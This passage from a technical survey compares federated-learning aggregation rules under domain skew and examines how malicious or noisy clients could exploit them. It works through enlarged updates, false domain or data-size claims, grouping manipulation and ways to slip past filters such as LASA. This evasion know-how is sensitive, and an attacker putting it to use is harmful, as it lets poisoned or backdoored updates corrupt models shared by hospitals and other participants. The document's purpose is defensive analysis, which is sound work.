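The sigmoid also makes the weights nearly equal. On PACS, with seven classes and four domains, its value is 0.45 for a client with almost no data, 0.56 for one with a quarter of all data and 0.61 for one with nearly all of it. The effect is easy to see with the client sizes from the milder FedDoM experiment, which range from 43 to 827 images. FedAvg would give those clients between 1.8% and 34.5% of the weight, and F2DC's formula between 9.3% and 11.5%. The domain totals would be:

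| Domain | Clients | FedAvg | Two-stage average | F2DC's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 2 | 16.7% | 25% | 19.9% |
| Cartoon | 3 | 23.5% | 25% | 29.6% |
| Painting | 3 | 20.5% | 25% | 29.4% |
| Sketch | 2 | 39.3% | 25% | 21.1% |

The last column mostly follows the number of clients per domain, so a domain with nine of the twelve clients would keep about three quarters of the weight.

The weight also depends on the number of classes, for no obvious reason. With the chosen $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a client's weight always rises with its share of the data when there are up to 12 classes, but with 13 or more it starts to fall once that share exceeds $1/Q$. Wang and colleagues tested only collections with seven or ten classes.

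When Wang and colleagues added the weights to FedAvg without the rest of F2DC, average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.4% on PACS and from 55.9% to 57.7% on Office-Caltech, a collection of object photographs from four sources. All eight domains improved, and the weakest domain in each collection gained the most (5.2 and 3.7 points). Adding the weights to the other parts of F2DC, which change how clients process image features, raised the averages by 1.1 and 1.5 points. The complete method beat FedAvg by 10 to 11 points, so most of its advantage comes from those other parts.

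These tests don't include a comparison with exactly equal client weights, so they can't show whether the discrepancy term contributes anything. Ignoring data size might be enough to produce the same gain.

### More weight for clients that the model fits badly

Some methods measure how well the global model suits each client. *Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity* (Chen, Huang and Ye, 2024) introduces FedHEAL, which gives more weight to clients whose models change most during training, on the reasoning that a large change shows a poor fit between the global model and the client's domain. Ideally, the server would choose weights that put the new global model at similar distances from all the client models. Finding such weights takes a lot of computation, so FedHEAL instead uses the squared length of each update and adjusts the weights with momentum,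 which carries over part of the previous adjustment.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, FedHEAL was more accurate than FedAvg on PACS (73.3% vs. 66.4%) and Office-Caltech (61.7% vs. 55.9%). On the four collections of digits, it raised accuracy on the computer-generated digits from 51.1% to 57.0% but lowered it on USPS from 89.8% to 87.0%.

FedHEAL gives an unusually long update more weight, whereas a robust aggregation rule treats it as a possible attack. Suppose we ignore momentum and make each client's weight proportional to the squared length of its update. If eleven clients send updates of length 1 and a twelfth sends one of length 3, the twelfth gets 9/20, or 45%, of the weight. At length 10 it gets about 90%. Enlarging an update therefore increases an attacker's influence twice, because the server also multiplies the larger update by a larger weight.

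FedHEAL also filters individual parameters. Chen and colleagues trained four clients from four domains and found that almost half of the parameters in one layer moved in the same direction in more than 90 of 100 rounds. They regard such consistent changes as important to the client's domain. For each parameter, the server therefore drops clients whose changes keep switching direction, then scales up the remaining weights so they add up to one. An attacker that pushes a parameter the same way every round would always pass this filter. If the honest clients' changes to that parameter fluctuate, the attacker could be the only client left, with all the weight for that parameter. This may partly explain why FedHEAL barely weakened the backdoor in the comparison by Tan and colleagues.

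*FedSemiDG* (2025), a method for mostly unlabeled medical images, starts with equal weights and then raises them for clients with a large "generalization gap". This gap is the difference between the global model's performance on a client's data and the best performance a local model could achieve on the same data. *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation* (2022) describes agnostic federated learning as putting the highest weight on the client with the largest error.

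Both ideas could give noisy clients more weight. If a client's software labels every 3 as a 6, a good global model appears to do badly on its data, while a local model can fit the wrong labels perfectly. The client then has both a large error and a large gap, so either method would increase its weight. A variant of agnostic learning limits this by setting a minimum weight for every client. With twelve clients and a minimum of 5%, no client can get more than 45% of the total weight.

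*Adaptive Dual-Weighting Framework for Federated Learning via Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite and gives more weight to clients whose models are confident on their own data. Random wrong labels would probably lower a client's confidence and therefore its weight, but a model can be very confident about consistently wrong labels. The paper's tests involved label skew. The weight counts confidence half as much as data size, so confidence decides a third of the total weight if the server scales each to add up to one across clients. Clients calculate and report their own confidence, so a client that reported an enormous value could get almost a third of the total weight without lying about its data size.

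Small reductions in weight offer little protection. *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example with five clients, three of them unreliable. An existing method that lowers a client's weight as its error rises gave each unreliable client a weight of 0.18 to 0.19 and each reliable one 0.23. Together, the unreliable clients still had about 55% of the total weight, compared with 60% under equal weights. The paper's own method avoids this problem because it can set a weight to zero, but the server has to identify the unreliable clients.

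### Choosing teachers by domain

An earlier method applied domain weights to the clients' predictions instead of their parameters. In FedD3A, by Su, Li and Xue (2022), in *Domain Discrepancy Aware Distillation for Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, the server has its own unlabelled images. It uses the client models as teachers, whose predictions serve as labels for training the global model. A model trained on sketches is probably a better teacher for a line drawing than for a photo, so the weights differ from image to image:

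1. Each client passes its data through the global model's feature extractor and calculates a matrix that describes the directions in which its features vary. It sends this matrix to the server with its trained model.
2. For each of its own images, the server measures how much of the image's feature vector lies in those directions. The closer the match, the more similar the image is to the client's domain.
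3. The server converts the similarities into teacher weights that add up to one.
4. It trains the global model to reproduce the weighted average of the teachers' predictions.

Su and colleagues tested the weighting on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The server held the clip art images, and five clients each held one of the other styles. After one round, average accuracy was 36.9% with equal teacher weights, 36.3% with random weights and 43.9% with similarity weights. Using only the most similar teacher for each image gave 42.0%. Using a domain classifier trained on all the clients' data, which a real server could not have, raised accuracy only to 44.5%.

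Averaging predictions is safer than averaging parameters because class probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A client with a teacher weight of 0.2 can shift any class probability in the combined label by at most 0.2, whatever it sends. But if all clients use the same kind of network, FedD3A starts each round of server training from the plain average of their parameters, and a client can still ruin that starting point by sending an enlarged update.

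A client can also falsify its matrix. If it sends the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, every image on the server appears to match the client's domain perfectly. FedD3A rescales the similarities by their spread before it calculates the weights, so a slightly higher similarity can produce a much larger weight. If four of five teachers are equally similar to an image and the fifth is more similar, the fifth gets about 75% of the weight, however small the difference. Su and colleagues did not test such an attack.

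### Twelve clients in three domains

Most of these papers report accuracy for honest clients and include no attack. An example with twelve clients shows how equal domain weights would affect a bad client. The clients have equal amounts of data, and nine are in domain A, two in B and one in C.

| | Plain average | Equal domain weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each client in A | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Each client in B | 8.3% | 16.7% |
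| The client in C | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| All nine clients in A together | 75% | 33.3% |

Equal domain weights help against a large group of malicious clients in one domain. Suppose all honest clients send the same update and malicious clients send that update with its sign reversed. If the nine clients in A are malicious, plain averaging moves the model backwards at half the normal speed, while equal domain weights still move it forwards at a third of the normal speed.

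Equal domain weights make an attack by the client in C much worse. Only 33% of the progress remains, compared with 83% under the plain average. One malicious client in C does as much damage as nine in A. The three clients in B and C together hold two thirds of the weight, whereas an attacker would need seven clients for a majority under the plain average.

Weighting by domain can likewise reduce or increase the error from noisy clients. If all the hospitals in A use the same faulty scanner software and their updates contain an identical error of length 1, weighting by domain reduces the error in the average from 0.75 to 0.33. But if all twelve clients have unrelated errors of that length, it raises the typical error in the average from 0.29 to 0.42, because the average then depends more on the three clients outside A.

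None of these weights limits what a client can do with an update of unlimited size. The two-stage average gives client $k$ in domain $u$ the weight

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Q}\cdot\frac{n_k}{N_u}$$

and the server calculates this from the reported domain and data size before it looks at the updates. The new global model is therefore still $\sum_k a_k w_k$, a weighted sum with fixed weights, and the proof by Blanchard and colleagues applies to it. If the other clients all send 1 for some parameter, a malicious client that wants the average to be 0 has to send −11 under the plain average. With equal domain weights, it has to send −26 from A but only −2 from C. An update of −2 is much harder to recognise as an attack.

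Equal domain weights also don't reduce the influence of attackers spread evenly across domains. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, two of the five clients in every domain are malicious. If all clients have the same amount of data, these attackers hold 40% of the weight whether the server averages all clients directly or averages within each domain first.

### False domains and false data sizes

The two-stage average relies on clients to report their own domains. If one client in A falsely reports that it is in C, its weight rises from 3.7% to 16.7%, and the weight of the honest client in C falls from 33.3% to 16.7%.

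A client gains even more by inventing a domain, if the server allows it. With four domains, each gets 25% of the total weight, so a client alone in the fourth gets the full 25%. If three clients from A each invented a different domain, together they would hold half of the total weight, compared with a quarter under the plain average.

A fixed list of domains stops this, but a large group of malicious clients can still defeat the protection by giving false labels. Suppose all nine clients in A are malicious. One stays in A, four claim to be in B and four claim to be in C. They then hold all of A's weight, two thirds of B's and four fifths of C's, or 82% of the total, compared with 75% under the plain average.

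A server that coordinates ten hospitals can often check each one's domain independently, for example by finding out which scanner it uses. Checking millions of phones is much harder. The server could also infer domains from information about the clients' features, but the clients produce that information too and could falsify it, as they could the matrices in FedD3A.

False data sizes matter less in the two-stage average than in federated averaging. If one client in A claims 9,100 examples and the other eleven clients report 100 each, that client gets 89% of the weight under FedAvg. In the two-stage average, it gets 92% of domain A's weight, which is 31% of the total. No false size can raise a client above $1/Q$ of the total weight. The client in C gains nothing by exaggerating because it is the only client in its domain.

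F2DC's formula is even less sensitive to false claims about dataset size, though Wang and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. With ten clients and the PACS settings, a client that claims to have nearly all the data gets only about 13% of the weight.

The server can also make it risky for clients to exaggerate how much data they have. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses the Huber rule to limit the influence of updates beyond a distance threshold, and it lowers that threshold for clients that report more data. Random variation in an honest client's gradient shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of examples, so a client that claims 100 times as much data should be about ten times closer to the others. This assumes that honest clients differ mainly by chance. Differences between domains don't shrink with more data, so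 the threshold could also penalise an honest hospital with a lot of data and an unusual scanner.

### What a cap on each weight adds

To limit the influence of the client in domain C, the server has to cap the final weights. Capping the reported data sizes, as Portnoy and colleagues proposed for federated averaging, would not help, because this client is alone in its domain and gets a third of the weight whatever data size the server uses.

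In the next table, the server caps every client's weight and shares the excess equally among the other domains, up to their own caps. The last two rows show how much progress remains if the malicious clients reverse their updates without enlarging them.

| | Plain average | Equal domains | Equal domains, cap of 20% | Equal domains, cap of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight of A | 75% | 33% | 40% | 55% |
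| Total weight of B | 17% | 33% | 40% | 30% |
| Total weight of C | 8% | 33% | 20% | 15% |
| Fewest clients with a majority | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Progress if all nine in A are malicious | −50% | 33% | 20% | −10% |
| Progress if the client in C is malicious | 83% | 33% | 60% | 70% |

A lower cap protects better against the client in C but returns weight to the large domain, A. Below about 16.7%, the nine clients in A have a majority of the weight again. A cap of 20% seems reasonable in this example because neither attack stops training. It reduces C's weight from a third to a fifth, however, which is a drawback if C's client is honest. There may be no good cap if one domain has most of the clients and several others have one each.

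In FedLAW, Parsa and colleagues cap each client's weight at $1/(K-b)$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $b$ is the number the server expects to be malicious. The weights must sum to 1, so each of the $K-b$ clients that the server keeps must have exactly this weight. With twelve clients and one expected attacker, each remaining client gets 9.1%, so the server could hardly give a rare domain any extra weight.

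A cap on weights helps only if the server also clips long updates. With a cap of 15% and every update clipped to length 1, the client in C can move the model by at most 0.15 per round, compared with 0.33 without the cap on weights. But a server that sets weights only from reported domains and data sizes would give a malicious client the same weight every round. To lower the weight of a client that behaves suspiciously, the server has to examine the updates. The fairest comparison is probably with other clients from the same domain, but C has only one client.

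## Comparing clients only with others from the same domain

An unusual update is less suspicious if every client with the same kind of data sends a similar one. A server can take this into account by making its comparisons inside each domain:

1. It works out which clients share a domain.
2. It compares each update with the others from that domain.
3. It drops or shrinks the outliers.
4. It combines the domains' results into one model, or keeps a separate model for each domain.

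Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained by 20 clients, five from each of four domains. The painting clients all send 1.2, the cartoon clients 0.8 and the sketch clients 5. Four photo clients send 1, and the fifth, which is malicious, sends 3. The median of all 20 values is 1.2, so a filter that drops every value more than 2.5 away from the median removes all five sketch clients and keeps the attacker. If the server compares clients only within each domain, the attacker stands out because the other photo clients all send 1, while the sketch clients all match each other. If the server then drops the attacker and averages the four domains equally, it gets 2, the same result as without the attack.

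### Finding each client's domain

If the server cannot verify the domains that clients report, it has to infer them from what the clients send. One clue is the direction of their updates, which *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler and Samek, 2021) uses to group clients whose data suit a common model. After ordinary federated training converges, the updates cancel out overall, but those from sketch clients may still point one way and those from photo clients another. The server can then separate the clients by direction and train a model for each group.

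Feature statistics can also give clues about a client's domain. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of each feature on the client's data and are sent with the model. *KD3A* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2020) uses these statistics to measure the distance between two domains. *FedCCA* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for differing data rather than attacks, has each client train an extra model that the server uses only for comparison. Each client then gets its own set of partners with similar extra models, so client A may learn from client B without B learning from A.

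FKPL, the method in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*, compares the images more directly. Each client shrinks its images to 32 × 32 pixels, so each image becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. For each class, the client then calculates the directions that account for most of the images' content, and it sends the server ten of these directions in total. The ten directions span a subspace, which is roughly the set of pictures you can make by mixing them. The server measures the smallest angle between each pair of clients' subspaces and keeps merging the closest groups of clients until the average angle between groups exceeds a threshold.

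Clustering takes place once, before training. It produced four clusters on each of three image collections, but with different thresholds (4.2°, 5.3° and 11.5°). Choosing a threshold may be hard without knowing how many domains to expect.

Grouping by subspace beat random grouping on PACS but not on Office-Caltech. On PACS, FKPL reached 67.0% average accuracy, against 61.3% for a control with random groups of the same sizes. On Office-Caltech, FKPL reached 73.0%, against 74.9% for the random groups. The right grouping probably mattered more on PACS because it has much larger differences in style.

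FKPL uses ordinary federated averaging within each cluster, so it carries out the first and last of the four steps but has no protection against a bad client between those steps.

### Separate models as a defence

According to the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute's overview *Federated Learning*, clustered learning can also reliably detect Byzantine clients, including attackers, and remove them from training by putting them in clusters of their own.

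If each cluster of clients has its own model, the server may not need to decide who is malicious. A cluster of attackers ruins only its own model, and an honest cluster with an unusual domain gets a model that suits it. But the standard method clusters clients only after ordinary training has converged, and an attacker can prevent convergence by sending enormous updates. To work as a defence, the method has to start grouping clients earlier, when updates from different domains may still look alike.

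The server also has to decide whom to trust when it recombines the clusters. FKPL combines them by running every image through all four clusters' feature extractors and joining the outputs into one list of 2,048 numbers. It never averages the extractors, so a malicious cluster can't overwrite the other three. The server then trains a classifier on the joined features, and the classifier could learn to ignore the malicious cluster's 512 numbers. However, the clients supply the labelled features for that training, so the attackers can interfere there too.

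### How many bad clients a domain of five can tolerate

The median within a domain of five clients tolerates two bad ones. With four such domains, this method can tolerate eight bad clients out of 20, but only if no domain has more than two. If three malicious clients in one domain all send the same value, that value becomes the domain's median. Those three are 15% of all clients, while a median over all 20 would tolerate nine, or 45%.

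The damage the three attackers can do depends on how the server combines the domain results. If it averages the four results equally, the captured domain has a quarter of the weight, and only a cap on the length of its result limits how far it can move the global model. If the server takes the median instead, the attackers need to capture two domains, which requires six clients. But the sketch domain then loses its influence again, because the median of 1, 1.2, 0.8 and 5 in the example above is 1.1. If each domain keeps its own model, the attack harms only the two honest clients in the captured domain.

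Attackers can choose which domain to concentrate in, but noisy clients usually can't. If three of the 20 clients are bad and placed at random, the chance that all three are in the same domain is about 3.5%. The chance that some domain has at least three bad clients is 29% with five bad clients in total and 92% with eight. Eight bad clients are therefore safe only if each domain has exactly two, which is unlikely by chance but is the arrangement Tan and colleagues used in their tests.

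Two bad clients out of five can still shift the median. If the three honest clients in a domain send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, two attackers who send very high values move the median to 1.2, and two who send very low values move it to 0.8. The result stays within the honest range, but the attackers choose which end, and pushing it the same way every round may be enough to insert a backdoor. Krum tolerates even fewer attackers in such a small group, because its condition allows only one bad client out of five.

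Comparing clients only within their domain also misses errors that the whole domain shares. For example, all five hospitals with a certain scanner might use the same faulty labelling software. Comparing them with other domains would show that the group is unusual, but not whether the scanner or the software is the cause.

### Attacks on the grouping

The inferred domain is only as reliable as the information the clients supply. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning*, Vo, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked FL+HC, which groups clients by their updates, and PACFL, which introduced the subspace comparison that FKPL uses. Their malicious clients first trick the server into grouping clients with different data, then move the group's average further from the model that each member needs. The attackers need no knowledge of the honest clients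 or the defence.

The attacks harmed up to 54% of clients and reduced accuracy by as much as 48%. When the attackers controlled 0.1% of clients, they still harmed about 4%, or roughly 40 clients per attacker. Two existing defences, FLTrust and FLAME, did not solve the problem. With FL+HC, the attacks still harmed up to 38% of clients, with accuracy losses of 18% to 38%.

One client could merge two domains under the subspace method, because the smallest angle between two subspaces is zero if they share a direction. A malicious client can send some directions typical of clip art and some typical of sketches, perhaps from public images, and appear close to both domains.

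Suppose there are five sketch clients and four clip-art clients, with an angle of 12° between any sketch client and any clip-art client. The server merges groups when the average angle between them is below 11.5°, so it keeps these two separate. If the malicious client, at 0° from all of them, joins the clip-art group, there are 25 pairs between the two groups, 20 at 12° and five at 0°. The average falls to 9.6°, and the server merges the groups. The honest clients from the two domains then look like outliers to each other, which the grouping was meant to prevent.

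Attackers can also form their own group, even if the server ignores declared domains. In the example with 20 clients, the server may put an attacker in a fifth domain by itself if its data summaries are unlike anyone else's. Its update would then pass the comparison because there are no other clients in the domain. Creating a domain this way takes only one client, while capturing an existing domain takes three. Requiring at least three clients per group would force the attacker to control more clients, but it would also disadvantage honest clients with rare data.

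*Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils* (Augello, De Paola and Lo Re, 2026) deals with attackers that create large numbers of fake clients, known as Sybils. Its method, Fed-RoSeC, first trains with all clients. It then measures the distances between the clients' models, taking account of the direction of each update, and sorts these distances into low, medium and high. The server groups clients with similar patterns of distances into clusters and scores each cluster by its average distance from the clients outside it. It treats clusters with intermediate scores as noisy. Suspicious clients use the global model to correct labels that are probably wrong, so the system can recover their data.

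Fed-RoSeC maintained high accuracy on Android malware with up to 80% of the training data corrupted. The attackers could swap labels but not alter their updates, and they all made the same swaps, which makes the attackers easier to group. The method also treats differences between clients mainly as signs of bad labels. In a federation with several domains, a few hospitals with an unusual scanner could form an equally distinct cluster.

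### Domains with one or two clients

Many federations don't have five clients per domain. In the FKPL experiments on Office-Caltech, the ten clients were spread as follows:

| Domain | Clients | Bad clients a median could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 4 | 1 |
| Amazon | 3 | 1 |
| Webcam | 2 | 0 |
| DSLR | 1 | 0 |

In a domain with two clients, the median is the same as the mean, and the server can detect that the clients disagree but not which one is wrong. In a domain with one client, the server has nothing to compare that client with. Three of the ten clients are therefore in domains that a single bad client can control.

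These small domains can benefit most from separate treatment. FKPL raised accuracy on DSLR from 44.7% to 76.7%, by far its largest improvement on this collection. Without other evidence that the DSLR client is honest, the server cannot preserve its full contribution and also limit the harm it could do.

### Agreement between domains

KD3A, from 2020, looks for that evidence in the other domains. It has several source domains with labelled data and a target domain with unlabelled images, and tries to produce a good model for the target. All the source models classify each target image, and the answers go through a vote:

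1. The method ignores models whose confidence is below a threshold, which rises during training from about 0.8 to 0.95.
2. It adds up the remaining predictions and chooses the class with the highest total.
3. It averages the predictions of the models that support this class, and counts those models.

The number of supporters multiplied by their average confidence gives the quality of the vote, and $Q$ is the sum over all images. A domain's weight is proportional to its data size times the amount by which $Q$ would fall without it:

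$$a_k \propto n_k\,\big(Q_{\text{all}}-Q_{\text{all except }k}\big)$$

Suppose four of five models identify an image as a dog and the fifth as a cat, all with confidence 0.95. The quality is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. Removing any one of the four would lower it to 2.85, so each of them contributes 0.95. Removing the fifth would leave it at 3.8, so that model contributes nothing.

Feng and colleagues tested this on DomainNet by mislabelling some of the images in its domain of real photographs. With 30% wrong labels, the domain's weight fell to about 5%. KD3A's final model had an average accuracy of 51.1%, compared with 49.8% and 48.9% for two other weighting methods and 50.7% when the server left the domain out. With 50% wrong labels, KD3A reached 50.6%, so keeping the domain no longer helped. One of the other methods weights domains by how similar their inputs are to the target's, so it cannot detect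 wrong labels, which leave the images unchanged. FKPL's subspaces also have this weakness when a client mislabels whole classes at random, because mixing up the classes may change the subspaces only slightly.

KD3A also gave a low weight to Quickdraw, a domain of very rough drawings whose only problem was being unlike the other domains' data. The low weight makes sense if the aim is a good model for another domain, since leaving Quickdraw out altogether gave 58.3%, slightly above KD3A's 58.1%. But it poorly serves a client that joined the federation to get a model for its own drawings. The later FedD3A method chooses teachers by their similarity to each image, which treats unusual domains better but no longer penalises wrong labels.

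The vote does not stop a careful attacker either. A backdoored model can agree with the other models on every ordinary image. The attacker can also multiply the parameters of the model's last layer by 1,000, which makes the model more confident without changing the classes it chooses. The model then passes the vote, and its last layer dominates the average. Three colluding domains out of five could also control the vote and leave the two honest domains with no weight.

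### A trusted example for each domain

A server with some reliable data does not need an honest majority in each domain. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with clustering. The server keeps one model per cluster. Each client picks the model with the lowest error on its own data, trains it and returns an update. The server also trains each model on a small, clean public dataset to obtain a reference update.

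The server then measures the cosine similarity between each client's update and the reference for that cluster. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server discards updates with a negative similarity, rescales the others to the length of the reference, and weights them by their similarity. Three clients with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.5 get 57%, 43% and 0% of the weight.

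If three of a domain's five clients reversed their updates, the server would discard all three, so the attackers would no longer control the domain. Enlarging their updates would not help them either. However, an update with a backdoor could still point broadly in the right direction. The server also needs clean examples that resemble each domain, and if a hospital has the only scanner of its kind, such examples may not exist elsewhere.

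### AdaShield-FL and the shape of the training curve

*Data Poisoning Attack Defense and Evolutionary Domain Adaptation* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) introduces AdaShield-FL, which checks the client's own training for signs of an attack. It is designed for hospitals that train a model to outline parts of the heart in MRI scans. In each round, a client sends its model, a covariance matrix describing how its image features vary together, and the sequence of errors it recorded during training.

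Training on poisoned images tends to make this error fall more slowly and fluctuate more. The server calculates how fast the error falls and how much that speed changes, and a small neural network uses the results to label the client malicious or benign. The server excludes clients labeled malicious from that round's averages of both the models and the covariance matrices.

The server also sends each client a label indicating whether it seems malicious. A client labelled malicious cleans its data before training again. It converts each scan to k-space, the frequency data that an MRI scanner records, and separates the information needed to rebuild the image from the information used to outline the heart. The attack mainly disturbs the information used for outlining, so the client rebuilds the scan from the other part. To reduce differences between scanners, every client also trains to bring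 its covariance matrix closer to the global one.

The experiments had eight clients. Four used M&Ms, a collection with scanners from several manufacturers, and four used ACDC, which has one manufacturer. Kim and Yoo chose two clients at random and altered their training images with three standard attacks (FGSM, PGD and C&W), which calculate small pixel changes that make a model fail. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the correct one, with 100% for a perfect match:

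| Method | M&Ms, attacked | M&Ms, no attack | ACDC, attacked | ACDC, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 68.1–69.3% | 86.4% | 67.0–67.3% | 85.9% |
| Best of five other methods | 72.5–73.2% | 87.5% | 70.6–71.8% | 86.3% |
| AdaShield-FL | 82.7–82.9% | 88.4% | 81.0–82.6% | 87.3% |

AdaShield-FL detected 91% to 96% of the malicious clients, and 94% to 99% of the clients it labelled malicious were malicious. Most of its advantage over the other methods came from cleaning the data. Under the PGD attack on M&Ms, detection alone raised the score from 68.8% to 74.8%. Adding domain adaptation raised it to 75.4%, and then adding data cleaning raised it to 82.9%.

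These results apply to clients whose data is poisoned but whose software works as intended. A client that can send anything could report a smooth, falling error and skip the cleaning. The "malicious" clients here behave more like noisy ones, even though an outside attacker altered their images. An honest hospital with difficult scans might also learn slowly, and the detector doesn't compare each client's error curve with others from the same domain.

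### When the server can see only the sum

Comparing clients requires their individual updates or other information about each client, but secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing the updates. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, 2021) explains that robust rules generally need either the individual updates or non-linear calculations such as sorting, which don't fit protocols built to reveal a sum.

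A server could run secure aggregation separately in each domain and receive only one sum per domain. It could then give the domains equal weight, but it could not find a bad client inside one of them. A client that is alone in its domain would also have no privacy, because the sum would be its own update.

Velicheti's method, SHARE, puts clients into random groups, securely averages the updates in each group, and filters the averages, so the server never sees an individual client's update. As with bucketing, one bad client corrupts its whole group's average. With 20 clients in groups of two, a median of the ten averages is certain to tolerate only four bad clients, instead of the nine that a median of individual updates would tolerate. Groups of five hide each client better but leave four averages, whose median is certain to tolerate only one bad client. Random groups also mix domains, so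 the server can no longer compare clients only with others from the same domain. If it formed groups within domains instead, a domain of five clients would provide only two averages, one from two clients and one from three, and the server couldn't tell which to trust.

EBS-CFL keeps the comparison within domains and hides both the updates and the clients' choice of cluster. A separate key distribution centre gives each client secret matrices for encoding its update. The server can discard encoded updates that point away from the reference and add up the rest, but it cannot decode any individual update. It can also check that each update has been scaled to a fixed length, so attackers cannot enlarge theirs.

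With this protection, the amount of data each client sends grows roughly in proportion to the number of clusters, and the client's computation grows with the square of that number. Four clusters would therefore require about four times as much data and 16 times as much computation as one. Clients also have to trust the key distribution centre not to share its keys with the server.

The information used to group clients can reveal their data even if their updates are hidden. FKPL computes its directions straight from the pixels, and the main direction for a class usually resembles an average of its images. If a client has only one image of a class and sends a direction for it, that direction is the image, apart from its overall brightness. The paper tests whether an attacker can reconstruct images from the features that clients share later, but it doesn't test reconstruction from these directions.

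## Combining the model layer by layer

Even within one domain, comparing clients by a single score for each update can miss an attack. The largest layers usually dominate the score, so an attacker can hide an outlier in a small layer.

Suppose every honest update has length 10 in one large layer and 0.5 in the classifier, so the whole update has length $\sqrt{10^2+0.5^2}=10.01$. An attacker trains the large layer honestly but sends a classifier update of length 3. Its whole update has length $\sqrt{10^2+3^2}=10.44$, only about 4% longer than an honest one, although the classifier part is six times as long as usual.

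Comparing the directions of whole updates doesn't help much either. If the attacker's classifier update points the opposite way from the honest ones but the rest of its update matches theirs, the cosine similarity between the whole updates is still 0.94, even though it is −1 for the classifier alone.

With ten equally weighted clients and identical honest updates, one such attacker cuts the classifier's progress to 30% of normal, and two reverse it. A cap of 10 on the whole update can allow even more damage, because an attacker can leave the large layer unchanged and send a classifier update of length 10, which is 20 times the usual length. A separate cap of 0.5 on the classifier would preserve 80% of the progress with one attacker, but the server would have to find a suitable cap for every layer, and normal lengths change during training.

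The median and the trimmed mean avoid this problem by treating each parameter separately. But this also means they miss patterns across parameters, such as a slight downward push on thousands of them at once. Filtering one layer at a time is a compromise between the two approaches.

### LASA: filtering by length and sign

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, propose a filter called LASA. Each round, the server does the following:

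1. It sparsifies each client's update, which means that it keeps the largest values, positive or negative, and sets the others to zero. In the main tests it keeps 70% of them.
2. For each client and layer, it calculates the length of the remaining update and the share of its non-zero values that are positive.
3. It turns both numbers into scores that measure how far the client is from the median client in that layer.
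4. In each layer, it drops every client with an extreme score on either measure and averages the rest with equal weights.

For a layer with values $x_j$, the share of positive values is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(x_j)}{\sum_j |\operatorname{sgn}(x_j)|}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive value, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. With 60 positive and 40 negative values, $\rho$ is 0.6. If $m_i$ is client $i$'s result on one of the two measures, its score is

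$$\lambda_i=\frac{m_i-\operatorname{median}(m_1,\dots,m_n)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across clients. Because the score is relative to the other clients, the server can use the same limits in every layer. Xu and colleagues set the limit for length to 1 or 2 and the limit for signs to 1 or 1.5, depending on the data set.

In the example with ten clients, nine classifier updates have length 0.5 and the attacker's has length 3. The median is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the attacker's score is 3.3. LASA therefore drops that update but keeps the attacker's harmless update to the large layer.

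The sign measure is useful against the LIE attack, in which the attackers in these tests send the mean minus half a standard deviation for each parameter. If the mean for some parameter is 0.2 standard deviations above zero, they send a value 0.3 standard deviations below zero. Each value is inconspicuous on its own, but a layer with thousands of them has noticeably fewer positive values than an honest client's layer.

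### Two ways past the filter

LASA scores an update by dividing its distance from the median by the standard deviation. A few outliers hardly affect the median, but a single one can inflate the standard deviation. Suppose eight classifier updates have length 0.5, one attacker sends length 3 and a second sends length 30. The standard deviation rises to 8.8. The second attacker's score is about 3.4, so LASA drops that update, but the first attacker's score is only 0.3. One attacker can therefore help another pass this filter by sending an extreme update, even though LASA drops the extreme one. A measure of spread based on medians would make this much harder.

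The other weakness is that the share of positive values doesn't capture an update's direction. The updates (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are opposites, yet both have length 1.41 and half of their values are positive. If about half of the values in an honest client's layer update are positive, an attacker can flip the sign of every value and barely change either measure.

This may explain a pattern in the results. Xu and colleagues tested eight attacks on six data sets, and on every one LASA's lowest accuracy came from the sign-flip attack, in which malicious clients simply reverse their updates. The drop was small, however. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the eight attacks, with 25% malicious clients:

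| Data set | Plain average, no attack | Plain average | Geometric median | SignGuard | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 86.3% | 10.1% | 50.3% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 13.0% | 63.4% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.0% | 1.4% | 39.0% | 47.6% | 62.9% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 84.3% | 1.3% | 22.6% | 79.4% | 81.7% |
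| Shakespeare (next character) | 63.7% | 24.2% | 52.6% | 59.8% | 62.6% |

SignGuard filters whole updates by length and direction. The other attacks included random noise, LIE, and three attacks that search for either the most harmful update that will still pass as normal or the one that does the most damage to a particular aggregation rule. In ByzMean, another attack, half of the attackers use LIE and the other half send whatever updates make the plain average equal to the first half's update. ByzMean applies the equation from the proof by Blanchard and colleagues.

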